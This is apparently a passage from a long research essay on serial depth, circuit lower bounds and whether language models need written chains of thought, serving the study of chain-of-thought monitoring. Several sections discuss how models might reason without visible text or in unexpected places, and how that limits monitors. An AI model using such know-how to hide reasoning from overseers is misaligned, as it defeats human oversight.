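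Opaque serial depth differs from depth in AC0 and TC0 because it allows only two inputs per gate. Adding 1,000 numbers contributes 10 to the opaque serial depth, and adding a million contributes 20. In TC0 both sums have the same fixed depth.

The pairing method that combined 64 shuffles in six rounds is an NC1 circuit. P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. If an efficient procedure can construct the circuits, every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most theorists believe each larger class contains problems that the smaller one does not.

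### From one forward pass to many

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies in TC0, provided its numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. For 32,768 tokens, log₂ n is 15, close to the 16 bits Gemma 3 uses for each number. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds up long lists of them, and takes weighted averages over all the earlier tokens. At this precision, circuits with majority gates can do each of these in a fixed depth. The number of layers doesn't change with the length of the text, so the depth of the whole pass is fixed too.

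A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate results. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer can imitate any circuit by writing down the output of one gate at a time. Each forward pass looks up a gate's inputs in the text so far and writes its output. A circuit with 10,000 gates takes about 10,000 tokens, however deep it is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in another paper that a transformer can solve every problem in P if it may write polynomially many tokens. So if P contains more than TC0, a transformer that writes out intermediate results can solve some problems that one answering at once cannot.

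These theorems show what some transformer could do given enough text. *Ceiling of a Task* examines how well an already trained transformer can perform without the content of its chain of thought. Its result applies to every training method.

### The ceiling and the Necessity theorem

The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(n, D, k) = the highest accuracy on random questions of length n, over all circuits with depth at most D and at most n^k gates

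One has to choose D and k before comparing circuits. Otherwise a lookup table would count, and every ceiling would be 100%.

*Ceiling of a Task* uses this to define three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits answers every question correctly. This is a weak property because the errors could be so rare that nobody ever sees one. A task is average-case serial if every shallow family fails on at least a fixed share of questions, such as 10%, once the questions are long enough. It is maximally serial if every shallow family does no better than guessing on long enough questions.

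The paper's example of a maximally serial task is tracking five cups through a sequence of shuffles drawn from the 60 even ones. A shallow circuit's accuracy on this task has a ceiling barely above 1 in 60. With all 120 shuffles, the task is only average-case serial, because a shallow circuit can work out whether the overall shuffle is odd or even and so do twice as well as guessing. A dial with 60 positions also has 60 possible answers, but a shallow circuit can reach 100% by adding up the turns, since their order doesn't matter.

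The Necessity theorem connects the ceiling to the chain of thought. Suppose a model writes its reasoning, and somebody then replaces it with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as filler or a copy of the question. The theorem states that

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

To prove it, the paper treats what remains as two stages, one that produces the replacement text from the question and one that runs the model to get an answer. Each stage is a shallow circuit, and joining them gives a circuit whose depth is the sum of theirs, which is still fixed. By definition, no such circuit can beat the ceiling for its depth and size. The argument gives a useful number only if someone knows the ceiling, and showing that the ceiling is below 100% requires proving a circuit lower bound.

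The bound for the cups depends on disguising the questions. If a shallow circuit did slightly better than 1 in 60 on random sequences of even shuffles, someone could use it to solve any sequence. They would add a random shuffle to the end of the first instruction and undo it at the start of the second, then do the same at each remaining join, with further random shuffles at the two ends. Each altered instruction is then equally likely to be any of the 60, so the circuit is as likely to succeed on a hard sequence as on an easy one. Undoing the random shuffles at the ends recovers the original answer. Running many disguised versions of the same sequence in parallel would turn even a slight edge over guessing into near-certainty.

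This is why knowledge helps so little with long random sequences of shuffles. No large group of cases is easier than the rest, so a solver can't get ahead by learning the common ones. Chess positions and computer networks generally can't be disguised like this, so knowing the familiar patterns still helps with them.

A related theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* limits how far training can shorten a chain of thought. If a shallow circuit could write chains nearly indistinguishable from the model's own, the model could not do much better than the ceiling. Training can therefore remove padding and steps that could run in parallel, but it can't compress the work of a maximally serial task into a fixed number of tokens.

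The theorems apply equally to latent reasoning and to reasoning written out in words. A fixed number of latent steps is still shallow, but a number that grows with the size of the question can exceed the limit of a single forward pass without producing any text. The theorems make serial work outside a single forward pass necessary, but whether people can read that work depends on the choice of architecture.

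### Experiments on shuffles and mathematics

The paper tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers, using sequences of eight to 128 even shuffles. Networks that learned to write the combined effect after each shuffle got every length right. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced this written chain, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about what guessing would give (1.67%). Networks trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, getting 71% to 80% right with them and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

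Other networks learned to answer without a chain. During training they received the correct combined shuffle at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain their failures. Deeper networks could follow more shuffles. On 64 shuffles, the four-layer network's accuracy had already collapsed, while the eight-layer network still got 88.6% right. The table compares how many shuffles each network could follow in one pass with the number that pairing would allow at one round per layer.

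| Layers | Shuffles followed in one pass | Pairing, one round per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | 4 |
| 4 | About 30 | 16 |
| 8 | About 110 | 256 |

The two smaller networks beat simple pairing, so a layer must be able to combine more than two shuffles at once. The largest network did much worse than simple pairing. Depth clearly matters, but these lengths also depend on what the networks happened to learn in training, and a better-trained eight-layer network might follow more than 110 shuffles.

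Two of the paper's other results show how easily a failure of training can look like a limit on what a network can compute. In one, four-layer networks were trained to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. All of them did no better than guessing, although a four-layer network can follow about 30 shuffles in one pass. The other result used a task that combined even shuffles of four cups with a five-position dial, which again gives 60 possible answers. Shallow circuits can solve this task perfectly, but networks without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128. They counted the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessed the rest. Another network might learn the missing method, and no theorem rules that out.

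The same problem affects the results for large models. Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters received the shuffles in words, as rotations of an object. With its full chain, the largest got 62% right on four rotations and 29% on eight. Without a chain, or with filler, no model exceeded 3% at any length. *Ceiling of a Task* presents this as a return to the predicted baseline, but a network with dozens of layers has ample depth to combine four rotations, which takes only two rounds of pairing. The models also did just as badly on the 60-position dial, whose ceiling is 100%. They seem not to have learned to do this kind of task without a chain.

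The paper also covers mathematics problems written for people. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a harder American competition. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one.

The models were using the text of their chains. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it got 33% right, and the answer had already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing all the text, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

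These results don't establish the ceiling of either benchmark. If the ceiling were 100%, the Necessity theorem would allow a model to lose nothing, so the losses measure how much these four models depend on text rather than how much the problems require it. A ceiling is also a property of a family of questions of every length, while a benchmark is a finite list. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could store each one in ten bits. On MATH-500, the models scored between 13% and 33% without a chain, and the largest did best. The paper points out that the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant as models grew. This is some evidence against rapid compilation, but it comes from only four models, all under 33 billion parameters.

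### Theorems about long questions

A more basic difficulty is that these limits apply only to questions that are long enough, and "long enough" depends on the circuit's depth and size. At two layers per round of pairing, a 100-layer transformer has room for 50 rounds, which is enough for

2^50 ≈ 1,100,000,000,000,000 shuffles

No model can read a text that long. The task is maximally serial by the definition, but a well-trained transformer of ordinary depth could solve every example anyone gave it without writing out intermediate steps.

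Bounds that need no unproved assumption have the same weakness. If a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits however long the text is, its forward pass lies in AC0, where circuits can't count. The light-switch task, which theorists call parity, is then maximally serial, and Johan Håstad and others have proved it. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a closely related bound. For long enough inputs, an AC0 circuit of depth D that always gets parity right needs at least about

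exp(n^(1/(D − 1))) gates

up to a constant factor in the exponent. At depth 3 and n = 10,000, this is e^100, or more than 10⁴³. But at depth 100 and n = 32,768, the exponent is 32,768^(1/99), which is about 1.1, so the formula demands about three gates. Raising that exponent just to 10 would take an input of 10^99 bits. A theorem can thus cover all possible knowledge and still exclude nothing that a real network might do.

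### The unproved assumption behind the cup result

The ceiling for the five cups depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. If they were the same, some family of fixed-depth circuits could follow the cups at every length, and the ceiling would be 100%. *Ceiling of a Task* takes its bound from a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which rests on the same assumption and so can't justify it. The paper also strengthens the assumption slightly, so that its bound holds for all sufficiently long sequences instead of only for infinitely many lengths.

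*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. Known bounds on TC0 circuits are weak. The best one for parity says that a circuit of depth D needs roughly n^(1 + 2.41^(−D)) wires. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,640 wires at depth 3 and 1,001 at depth 10, or barely one wire per input. A small improvement may be enough to settle the question. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that the two classes must differ if a bound of this form holds for some of the hardest problems in NC1 with 2.41 replaced by any number above 1.

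The methods that worked for AC0 don't carry over to TC0. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) explains that they run into the "natural proofs" barrier, Razborov and Rudich's result on why a broad type of argument can't give strong bounds for TC0. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves a much larger bound, close to n³ wires, but only for two-layer circuits.

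AI systems proved several major theorems about circuits in November 2026, though not this one. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each proved on 23 November that VP and VNP differ, which means that some easily defined expressions need enormous circuits of additions and multiplications. The result is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

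The next day, OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication that contained another important result the company had not announced. Two complexity theorists, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir, noticed it. According to Fakti.bg, the proof shows that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to n. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir raised his estimate of the chance that somebody will resolve P versus NP from perhaps 1% to 5%. The bound applies to circuits of any depth, but it sets a minimum number of gates, not of serial steps, so it would not stop a large network from checking a list in one pass.

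Events that autumn also give reason for caution about assuming that problems are hard. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes how an Anthropic model supplied the key idea for refuting two such assumptions. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but the new method takes n^1.9992. Like the disproof of ETH, this result overturned a respected belief without making any practical problem easier. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 could also have no practical effect, because the circuits might be far too large to build.

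Either answer would change little for monitoring. Tracking five cups already takes so few rounds that a 100-layer network can follow any sequence it can read. To force such a network to write out intermediate steps on inputs of realistic length, a task must need depth that grows much faster than log n. The time-lock puzzle appears to be such a task for a solver who doesn't know the factors. It is harder to tell whether anything an AI system might secretly plan also needs that much depth.

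### Most functions have no small circuit

One argument for hardness needs no assumption at all, and Claude Shannon used it in 1949. It compares the number of possible tasks with the number of possible circuits. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, questions of 20 bits, and a yes-or-no task assigns an answer to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such tasks. Now consider circuits with 20,000 two-input gates. Each gate does one of 16 operations on two values, chosen from the 20 inputs and the other gates. The number of circuits is therefore at most

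(16 × 20,020²)^20,000 ≈ 2^652,000

So all but a tiny fraction of these tasks need more than 20,000 gates. The same reasoning applies to large networks. A design with 432 billion bits of weights, like the 27-billion-parameter network mentioned earlier, allows at most 2^(432 billion) different networks. A yes-or-no question of five characters takes 40 bits, so there are about 1.1 trillion such questions and about 2^(1.1 trillion) tasks. Almost all of these tasks are beyond every network of this design, however it is trained.

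This is a limit on knowledge in the fullest sense, but it doesn't support the serial-depth argument. Writing out its reasoning wouldn't help the network, because a chain of thought adds no information beyond what is already in the weights and the question. These tasks also don't need many serial steps. A lookup table for five-character questions needs a trillion entries, but finding the right one takes only about 40 rounds of halving the table. A typical task in this count is a list of answers with no pattern, whereas the plans that worry people have a pattern that some planner could find. The counting argument doesn't identify any particular task as hard, whether useful or not.

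### Planning under uncertainty

Planning offers better evidence of serial work. A standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards. The task is to choose the actions that maximize expected total reward.

Suppose a traveller has two days left. At the north camp, the best choice on the second day is worth 5 points on average, and at the south camp it is worth 2. On the first day, one path earns nothing but leads to the north camp with probability 80% and to the south camp otherwise. The other earns 3 points and always leads south. The first path is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, and the second is worth 3 + 2 = 5, so the traveller should go south. Comparing the paths on the first day requires first knowing the values for the second. With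 100 days, the standard method works backwards through 100 rounds.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this kind of planning is P-complete, which makes it as hard to parallelize as any problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve efficiently. A fast parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into a planning problem. If planning had circuits whose depth grew only slightly with the size of the problem, everything in P would have them too, which most theorists think very unlikely.

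They also proved that the difficulty disappears when every action has only one possible result. A planner can then find the best route between every pair of situations for each short stretch of days, and join neighbouring stretches in pairs, as with the cups. When chance is involved, the best choices in one stretch depend on the values of all the situations in which it might end. A full summary of the stretch would have to cover every strategy that might turn out best, and the number of such strategies can grow exponentially.

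Even so, the theorem doesn't show that a particular plan needs many serial steps. Like most hardness results, it concerns worst cases, which its proof constructs by encoding the calculations of arbitrary circuits as planning problems. A real attack on a company's computers may be nothing like these cases, and a planner might remember or recognise the best first action.

A planner can also often save most of the work by accepting a slightly worse plan. Suppose each day's reward counts for 90% as much as it would a day earlier. Each backward round then shrinks the error in the estimated values by at least a tenth, so 44 rounds shrink it a hundredfold, even if the process being planned never ends. With 1,000 situations and eight actions, a round takes about 16 elementary operations in series: one to multiply, ten to add up the possible results, two to apply the discount and the reward, and three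 to find the best action. The 44 rounds therefore take about 700 operations in series, compared with the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted for Gemma 3 1B. A network would still need enough room for the calculation and would have to learn the method in training, but depth alone would not force it to write anything down.

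## What language models can do without written reasoning

Researchers measure a model's need for its chain of thought on a task, called necessity, by asking the model the same question twice. They let it reason in text one time and tell it to answer immediately the other.

### The same puzzles on eleven models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran this test on 11 models with five families of puzzles. They define

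necessity = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy when answering at once

In an earlier report on the experiments, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot called this decode-necessity, because each puzzle encodes a letter from A to D that the model has to work out. Every family has three levels of nominal difficulty. In the table, letters in calculations stand for numbers (A = 0, B = 1 and so on), and "mod 4" is the remainder after division by 4. The final result converts back to a letter in the same way.

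| Family | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arithmetic | (X + D) mod 4 | (D × V + X) mod 4 |
| Multiplication | (381 × 350) mod 4 | (42,098 × 4,657) mod 4 |
| Repeated rule | Start with x = 3, replace x with (83x + 15) mod 97 three times, then take x mod 4 | A similar rule, eight times |
| Elimination | Not A, and in an odd position | At most third, at least second, and in an odd position |
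| Lookup in a list | Work out (D + V) mod 4, then move that many places along from the start of CBDA | The same, with a multiplication and an addition |

With text, nearly every model solved nearly every puzzle, so differences in necessity come from accuracy without text. Guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that always succeeds with text and can only guess without it has a necessity of about 0.75.

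Necessity depends on both the model and the task. Most models needed text for multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, with a necessity of at most 0.12. Dhoot's earlier report also named GPT-5.5 as an exception, but that model's necessity was between 0.44 and 0.56, which suggests it got only about half the answers right without text. On the elimination puzzles, most models could answer without text, but two open models, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B, often could not.

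For most models, accuracy without text was also roughly the same at all three nominal levels of a family. Some of the harder levels add length without adding many serial steps. Applying the repeated rule in the table twice is the same as replacing x once with (2x + 96) mod 97, so a solver can combine rounds in pairs, as with the shuffled cups. Eight rounds then take three stages of combining and one calculation.

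The multiplication puzzles have an even better shortcut. Because 100 is a multiple of 4, only the last two digits of each number matter, so 381 × 350 leaves the same remainder as 81 × 50 when divided by 4. Opus 4.8's success therefore doesn't show that it can multiply five-digit numbers without written reasoning. A solver who looked only at the last digit of each number could tell whether the product was odd or even, guess between the two remaining answers, and score about as well as GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B did worse as the numbers grew, so they probably didn't rely on the last two digits. The scores can't show whether Opus 4.8 has a better method, more practice or more layers.

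A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain OLMo3-32B's failure on elimination puzzles. Without written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 83% with one constraint to 28% with two and 4% with three. Since 4% is far below chance, the model must have been choosing wrong answers systematically. Checking three simple constraints against four letters takes very little depth, and the constraints can be checked in parallel.

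### Two facts in one pass

The steps in a question are easier to count when it links facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. Without written reasoning, it has to do these two lookups in sequence as information moves up through its layers. Information can't move back down, so the model can use the second fact only if that fact is stored in a higher layer than the first.

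A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model did both lookups. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson's name and "United States" often appear in the same texts, so a model could have learned to connect them without using the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

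Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, to exclude pairs a model could have memorized. They dropped questions that a model could answer after they removed the name, and counted only those where the model knew each fact separately. Scores without these precautions were about three times as high.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, the best of them from 2024. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. However, its score without written reasoning was 84.5% when the connecting fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and only 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions went through a year, which explains the low overall score. Both kinds of question need two lookups, and the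 same network answered both, so depth alone can't explain the difference. They suspect that the model did better on countries because facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

These precautions are imperfect because outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. They can search that of OLMo 7B, a small open model whose complete training record is public. At some point in training, OLMo 7B answered 13 of 110 suitable questions without written reasoning, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two separate facts first. The first and last items had never appeared together in its training data.

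Experiments with invented facts are better controlled. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that a fictional Russ was married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts always appeared in separate documents. The models learned each fact and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but without writing it out they did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. Training on hundreds of similar questions with immediate answers didn't help. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones didn't help either, so the order of storage can't be the whole problem.

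When both facts appeared in the same training document or in the question's prompt, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer without written reasoning. Success with shared documents is weak evidence that the model performed two lookups, because it may have learned to connect Russ directly with Showing.

Tests that combined invented and real facts gave much stronger evidence. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model couldn't simply recall the pair. Across 17 sets of such facts, it got about 20% right without written reasoning, compared with about 65% when the question named the real item directly. The model can therefore take two steps without writing them out, but not reliably.

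*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) attributes much of this unreliability to how training stores new facts. Suppose a model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan. Ordinary training makes it more likely to output "Japan" when asked for that person's country. But to name the country's head of state, the model needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers like the one it forms when it reads the word "Japan". Ordinary training leaves the middle-layer representation close to the one for the person's old country. When Shi copied the right representation into place and changed nothing else, accuracy in one model rose from at most 28% to about 55%.

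Shi then trained models to form these representations themselves. On the mixture of invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 17% to 49%. The training added no layers and included no two-step questions, but a better representation let the model use depth it already had. So a model can fail without text because of how it learned a fact, and a change in training can remove its need for text without changing d.

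Practice can have a similar effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. It learned to combine facts that had never appeared together, but only if the second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions. When the model was trained on that fact only by itself, the lower layers learned to look it up and the upper layers learned only to turn the result into an answer.

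Giving the bottom four and top four layers the same weights fixed this, because the upper layers could then do any lookup the lower ones had learned. The result is a looped network of four layers that run twice, so the total depth is still eight. Looping can therefore reduce the need for text even when d stays the same.

A large network may not learn to combine facts at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained under controlled conditions on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of three other people was born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, correctly answered some two-step questions when the facts were in the prompt. The questions were different,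 but the comparison suggests that training matters as well as size.

### Removing the written steps gradually

Researchers can also produce compilation on purpose. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to write out the steps of long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then 408, with each number's digits reversed. They then deleted these steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting with the earliest, and continued training until only the question and answer remained. The table compares this method with training on only questions and answers from the start.

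| Digits in each number | Tokens of working removed | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

The model saw 808,000 training examples. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Multiplication needs far fewer than 246 serial steps, so the model did not have to fit that many into its 12 layers. The written working was long because the method did one thing at a time. In 12 × 34, the tens digit comes from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. A network can compute these two products, and all the other products of single digits, at the same time. The model also writes its answer of up to 18 digits one digit at a time, starting with the units. Each digit takes another forward pass, which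 can use the digits already written.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through the same gradual removal of written steps. The first layer forms products of pairs of digits and stores them at different positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the products it needs for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, for example, it retrieves three products that contribute directly and others that determine the carry.

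With ordinary training, the same two-layer network got less than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer network. More depth didn't help, because neither network learned the method. Bai and colleagues confirmed this by adding a training signal that made the two-layer network track the running sum. Accuracy then reached 99% without any written steps in training, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute.

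*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the digits are laid out. Writing them in a single row separates digits that have to interact. If they are arranged in a two-dimensional grid instead, a network with only 321 parameters can multiply by applying the same local rule repeatedly. The grid is a better representation of the task, but repeating the rule still takes serial steps, so the small number of parameters doesn't mean that the calculation is shallow.

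Deng and colleagues couldn't gradually remove all the working for 11-digit numbers, though with part of it removed the model still got more than 70% right at four times the speed. On grade-school word problems, gradual removal brought Mistral 7B, a larger model, to 51% without written working, compared with 38% for ordinary training and 68% with full working. The process was also unstable, as two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seeds could end with one succeeding and the other failing.

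*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks trained by gradually removing written steps turn each step into a layer. One task was to follow a dial with a fixed number of positions through 15 to 25 turns. Networks trained only on the final position failed, while gradual removal often worked with four layers and sometimes with one. For a given number of parameters, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones. This suggests the networks were learning to do the steps in parallel rather than one per layer.

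Difficulty also depended on the number of positions on the dial. Dials with 11 or 13 positions were harder than dials with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A network can follow a 15-position dial as a three-position dial and a five-position dial at once, but a 13-position dial can't be split this way.

As training removed more of the text, the networks became less accurate on sequences whose turns added up to unusual totals. Networks that wrote out every position had little trouble with these. Training had replaced many written steps with a faster shortcut that worked on familiar inputs but did not always give the same answer as the written steps. The light-switch networks had used a similar shortcut when they memorised which common totals were odd.

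Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that gradually removing written reasoning during training can teach a simplified one-layer network a task believed to be too hard to learn efficiently from answers alone. The task is to find out which of many switches matter and whether an odd number of those are on. Written reasoning can therefore help a network learn a method that it can later use without writing.

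### Shorter reasoning on the same questions

If ordinary training also compiles tasks, we might expect newer models to write less on the same questions. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science, counting the tokens in both the reasoning and the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
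| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 90.0% | 13,271 |

Claude's responses shrank to just over a quarter of their length from one version to the next, while GPT's became about 50% longer at the same effort setting, so there is no consistent trend. The questions may exaggerate these differences, because Du and colleagues chose those where response length varied most between models.

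With the shorter Claude responses, accuracy rose from 70% to 85% in science but fell from 88% to 81% in mathematics. The science result comes from only 40 questions, so it could partly be luck. If the drop in mathematics is real, Opus 4.7 may have left out some working it still needed.

Larger models can also be more concise than smaller ones of the same generation. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters cut the average response to less than a quarter of its length and raised accuracy from 21.5% to 67.5%. Compilation could explain this, but so could greater depth. Since the smaller model got most questions wrong, much of its extra text may also have come from failed attempts.

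A shorter response can contain as many serial steps as a longer one. "7 + 5 = 12" contains the same step as "Now I need to add seven and five, which gives me twelve". A model can also save thousands of tokens by checking its answer once instead of three times. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after further training, used 2.9 times fewer tokens and scored slightly higher. The training may have removed padding, taught the model better methods, or both. Extra depth can't be the reason, because the architecture didn't change.

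Some written steps have little influence on the answer even when they look like part of the calculation. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that on grade-school mathematics problems, steps after about the first 85% of the chain contribute almost nothing. On two logic tasks, that point ranged from roughly 70% of the chain to its end. Cutting these late steps would shorten the text without reducing the serial work behind the answer. But it would remove less than a third of the steps, so it couldn't account for a drop as large as the one between the two Claude models.

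Longer reasoning is just as ambiguous. GPT-5.5 got more questions right than GPT-5.4, and it may have used the extra tokens to check its work or try other approaches rather than to work through a solution with more steps. Testing both models on the same questions without written reasoning would be more informative, because a model's score would improve if it had learned to do more of the work without writing it out, but not if it had only learned to cut padding.

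## What today's measurements can say about a more capable model

The compilation objection is about models that don't exist yet, so anyone who applies the serial-depth argument to a stronger model has to infer how hard its tasks will be for it from measurements of what today's weaker models managed to do.

### What a success or a failure shows

If a model reliably answers new questions without writing anything first, then a network of its depth can do that kind of task, so s(T, K) is at most d for that model's knowledge. The result carries over to later models that are at least as deep and wide, because they could implement the same method, although their training may not produce it. A failure shows only that one model, trained and prompted in one way, did not do the task.

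Testers still have to check that a success is real. *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model scored highly on the 2025 AIME without a chain of thought, though most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this to the benchmark having leaked into the training data. On mathematics problems that hadn't leaked, Opus 4.6 had a silent time horizon of only about 2.4 minutes, meaning that without written reasoning it solved about half of the problems that take people that long.

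Models can also reason somewhere the testers forgot to block. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, warns that closing off the space reserved for reasoning isn't enough, because a model can reason in its reply to the user. Testers can prevent this by limiting the reply to a single letter or a few tokens. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), people outside the AI companies can't see the hidden prompts or check how the companies count reasoning tokens, so they may not know whether an answer was really immediate.

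Failures have many more possible explanations. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, the silent time horizon of Opus 4.6 rose 38%, from 2.4 to 3.3 minutes, although the model had learned nothing new and had no more layers. Scoring also affects the results. Dhoot's main results count only the runs in which a model gave an answer. Under pressure to answer at once, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B often gave none, and counting those runs as wrong makes both models look more dependent on text.

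A model may have the right information and fail to use it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested how far models could count before they lost track. Beyond that point, a weakened signal of the count remained in the early layers of open models but did not reach the output. Better training might fix that without adding layers.

### Four reasons to call a task hard

People call tasks hard for several reasons. The table ranks four of them by how well they still apply to a stronger solver, starting with the one that applies best.

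| Reason | Whom it covers | What else must be true of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A proved bound | Every network of a given depth and size | It stays within that depth and size, and the questions are long enough |
| The best known algorithm | Everyone who has looked for a better one | Neither people nor AI systems have found a shorter method |
| Current models fail | Those models, as trained and prompted | It has not learned a shorter method and is not much deeper |
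| People need a long time | People | Human working time reflects the number of serial steps |

A proved bound holds whatever the model has learned, but it may not hold for a deeper model. Using the pairing method, a 100-layer network has enough layers to combine up to 2^50 shuffles, and a 150-layer network has enough for 2^75, more than 30 million times as many. Many bounds also depend on an unproved assumption.

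The best known algorithm gives only an upper limit on s. A method with 60 steps shows that the task needs at most 60, but a shorter method may exist. If nobody has found one, that is stronger evidence that none exists when the problem has been studied a lot, as the time-lock puzzle has. Even then, the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason for caution, especially since AI systems found it and developers can train later models on whatever methods earlier ones discover. Open-ended planning usually has no agreed best algorithm.

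Many current models can fail at the same task without having hit a shared limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up the values of several keys and adding them together. Without a chain of thought, four models with between 27 billion and about a trillion parameters could not reach 80% accuracy on more than six keys. But a network can do the lookups in parallel, and adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, so these models surely had enough layers. They probably hadn't learned to do the task reliably, and a more capable model might learn to.

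Human working time is the weakest ground for concluding that a problem needs written reasoning, because it includes reading, writing and checking, and because people do so little in parallel. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes most people several minutes with a pencil, but Deng and colleagues taught a 12-layer network to do it without writing out the steps. Time is still useful for comparing models on the same problems. But the 3.3-minute figure was measured on Opus 4.6, and it doesn't show that every model needs written reasoning for a ten-minute problem.

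### An invented example

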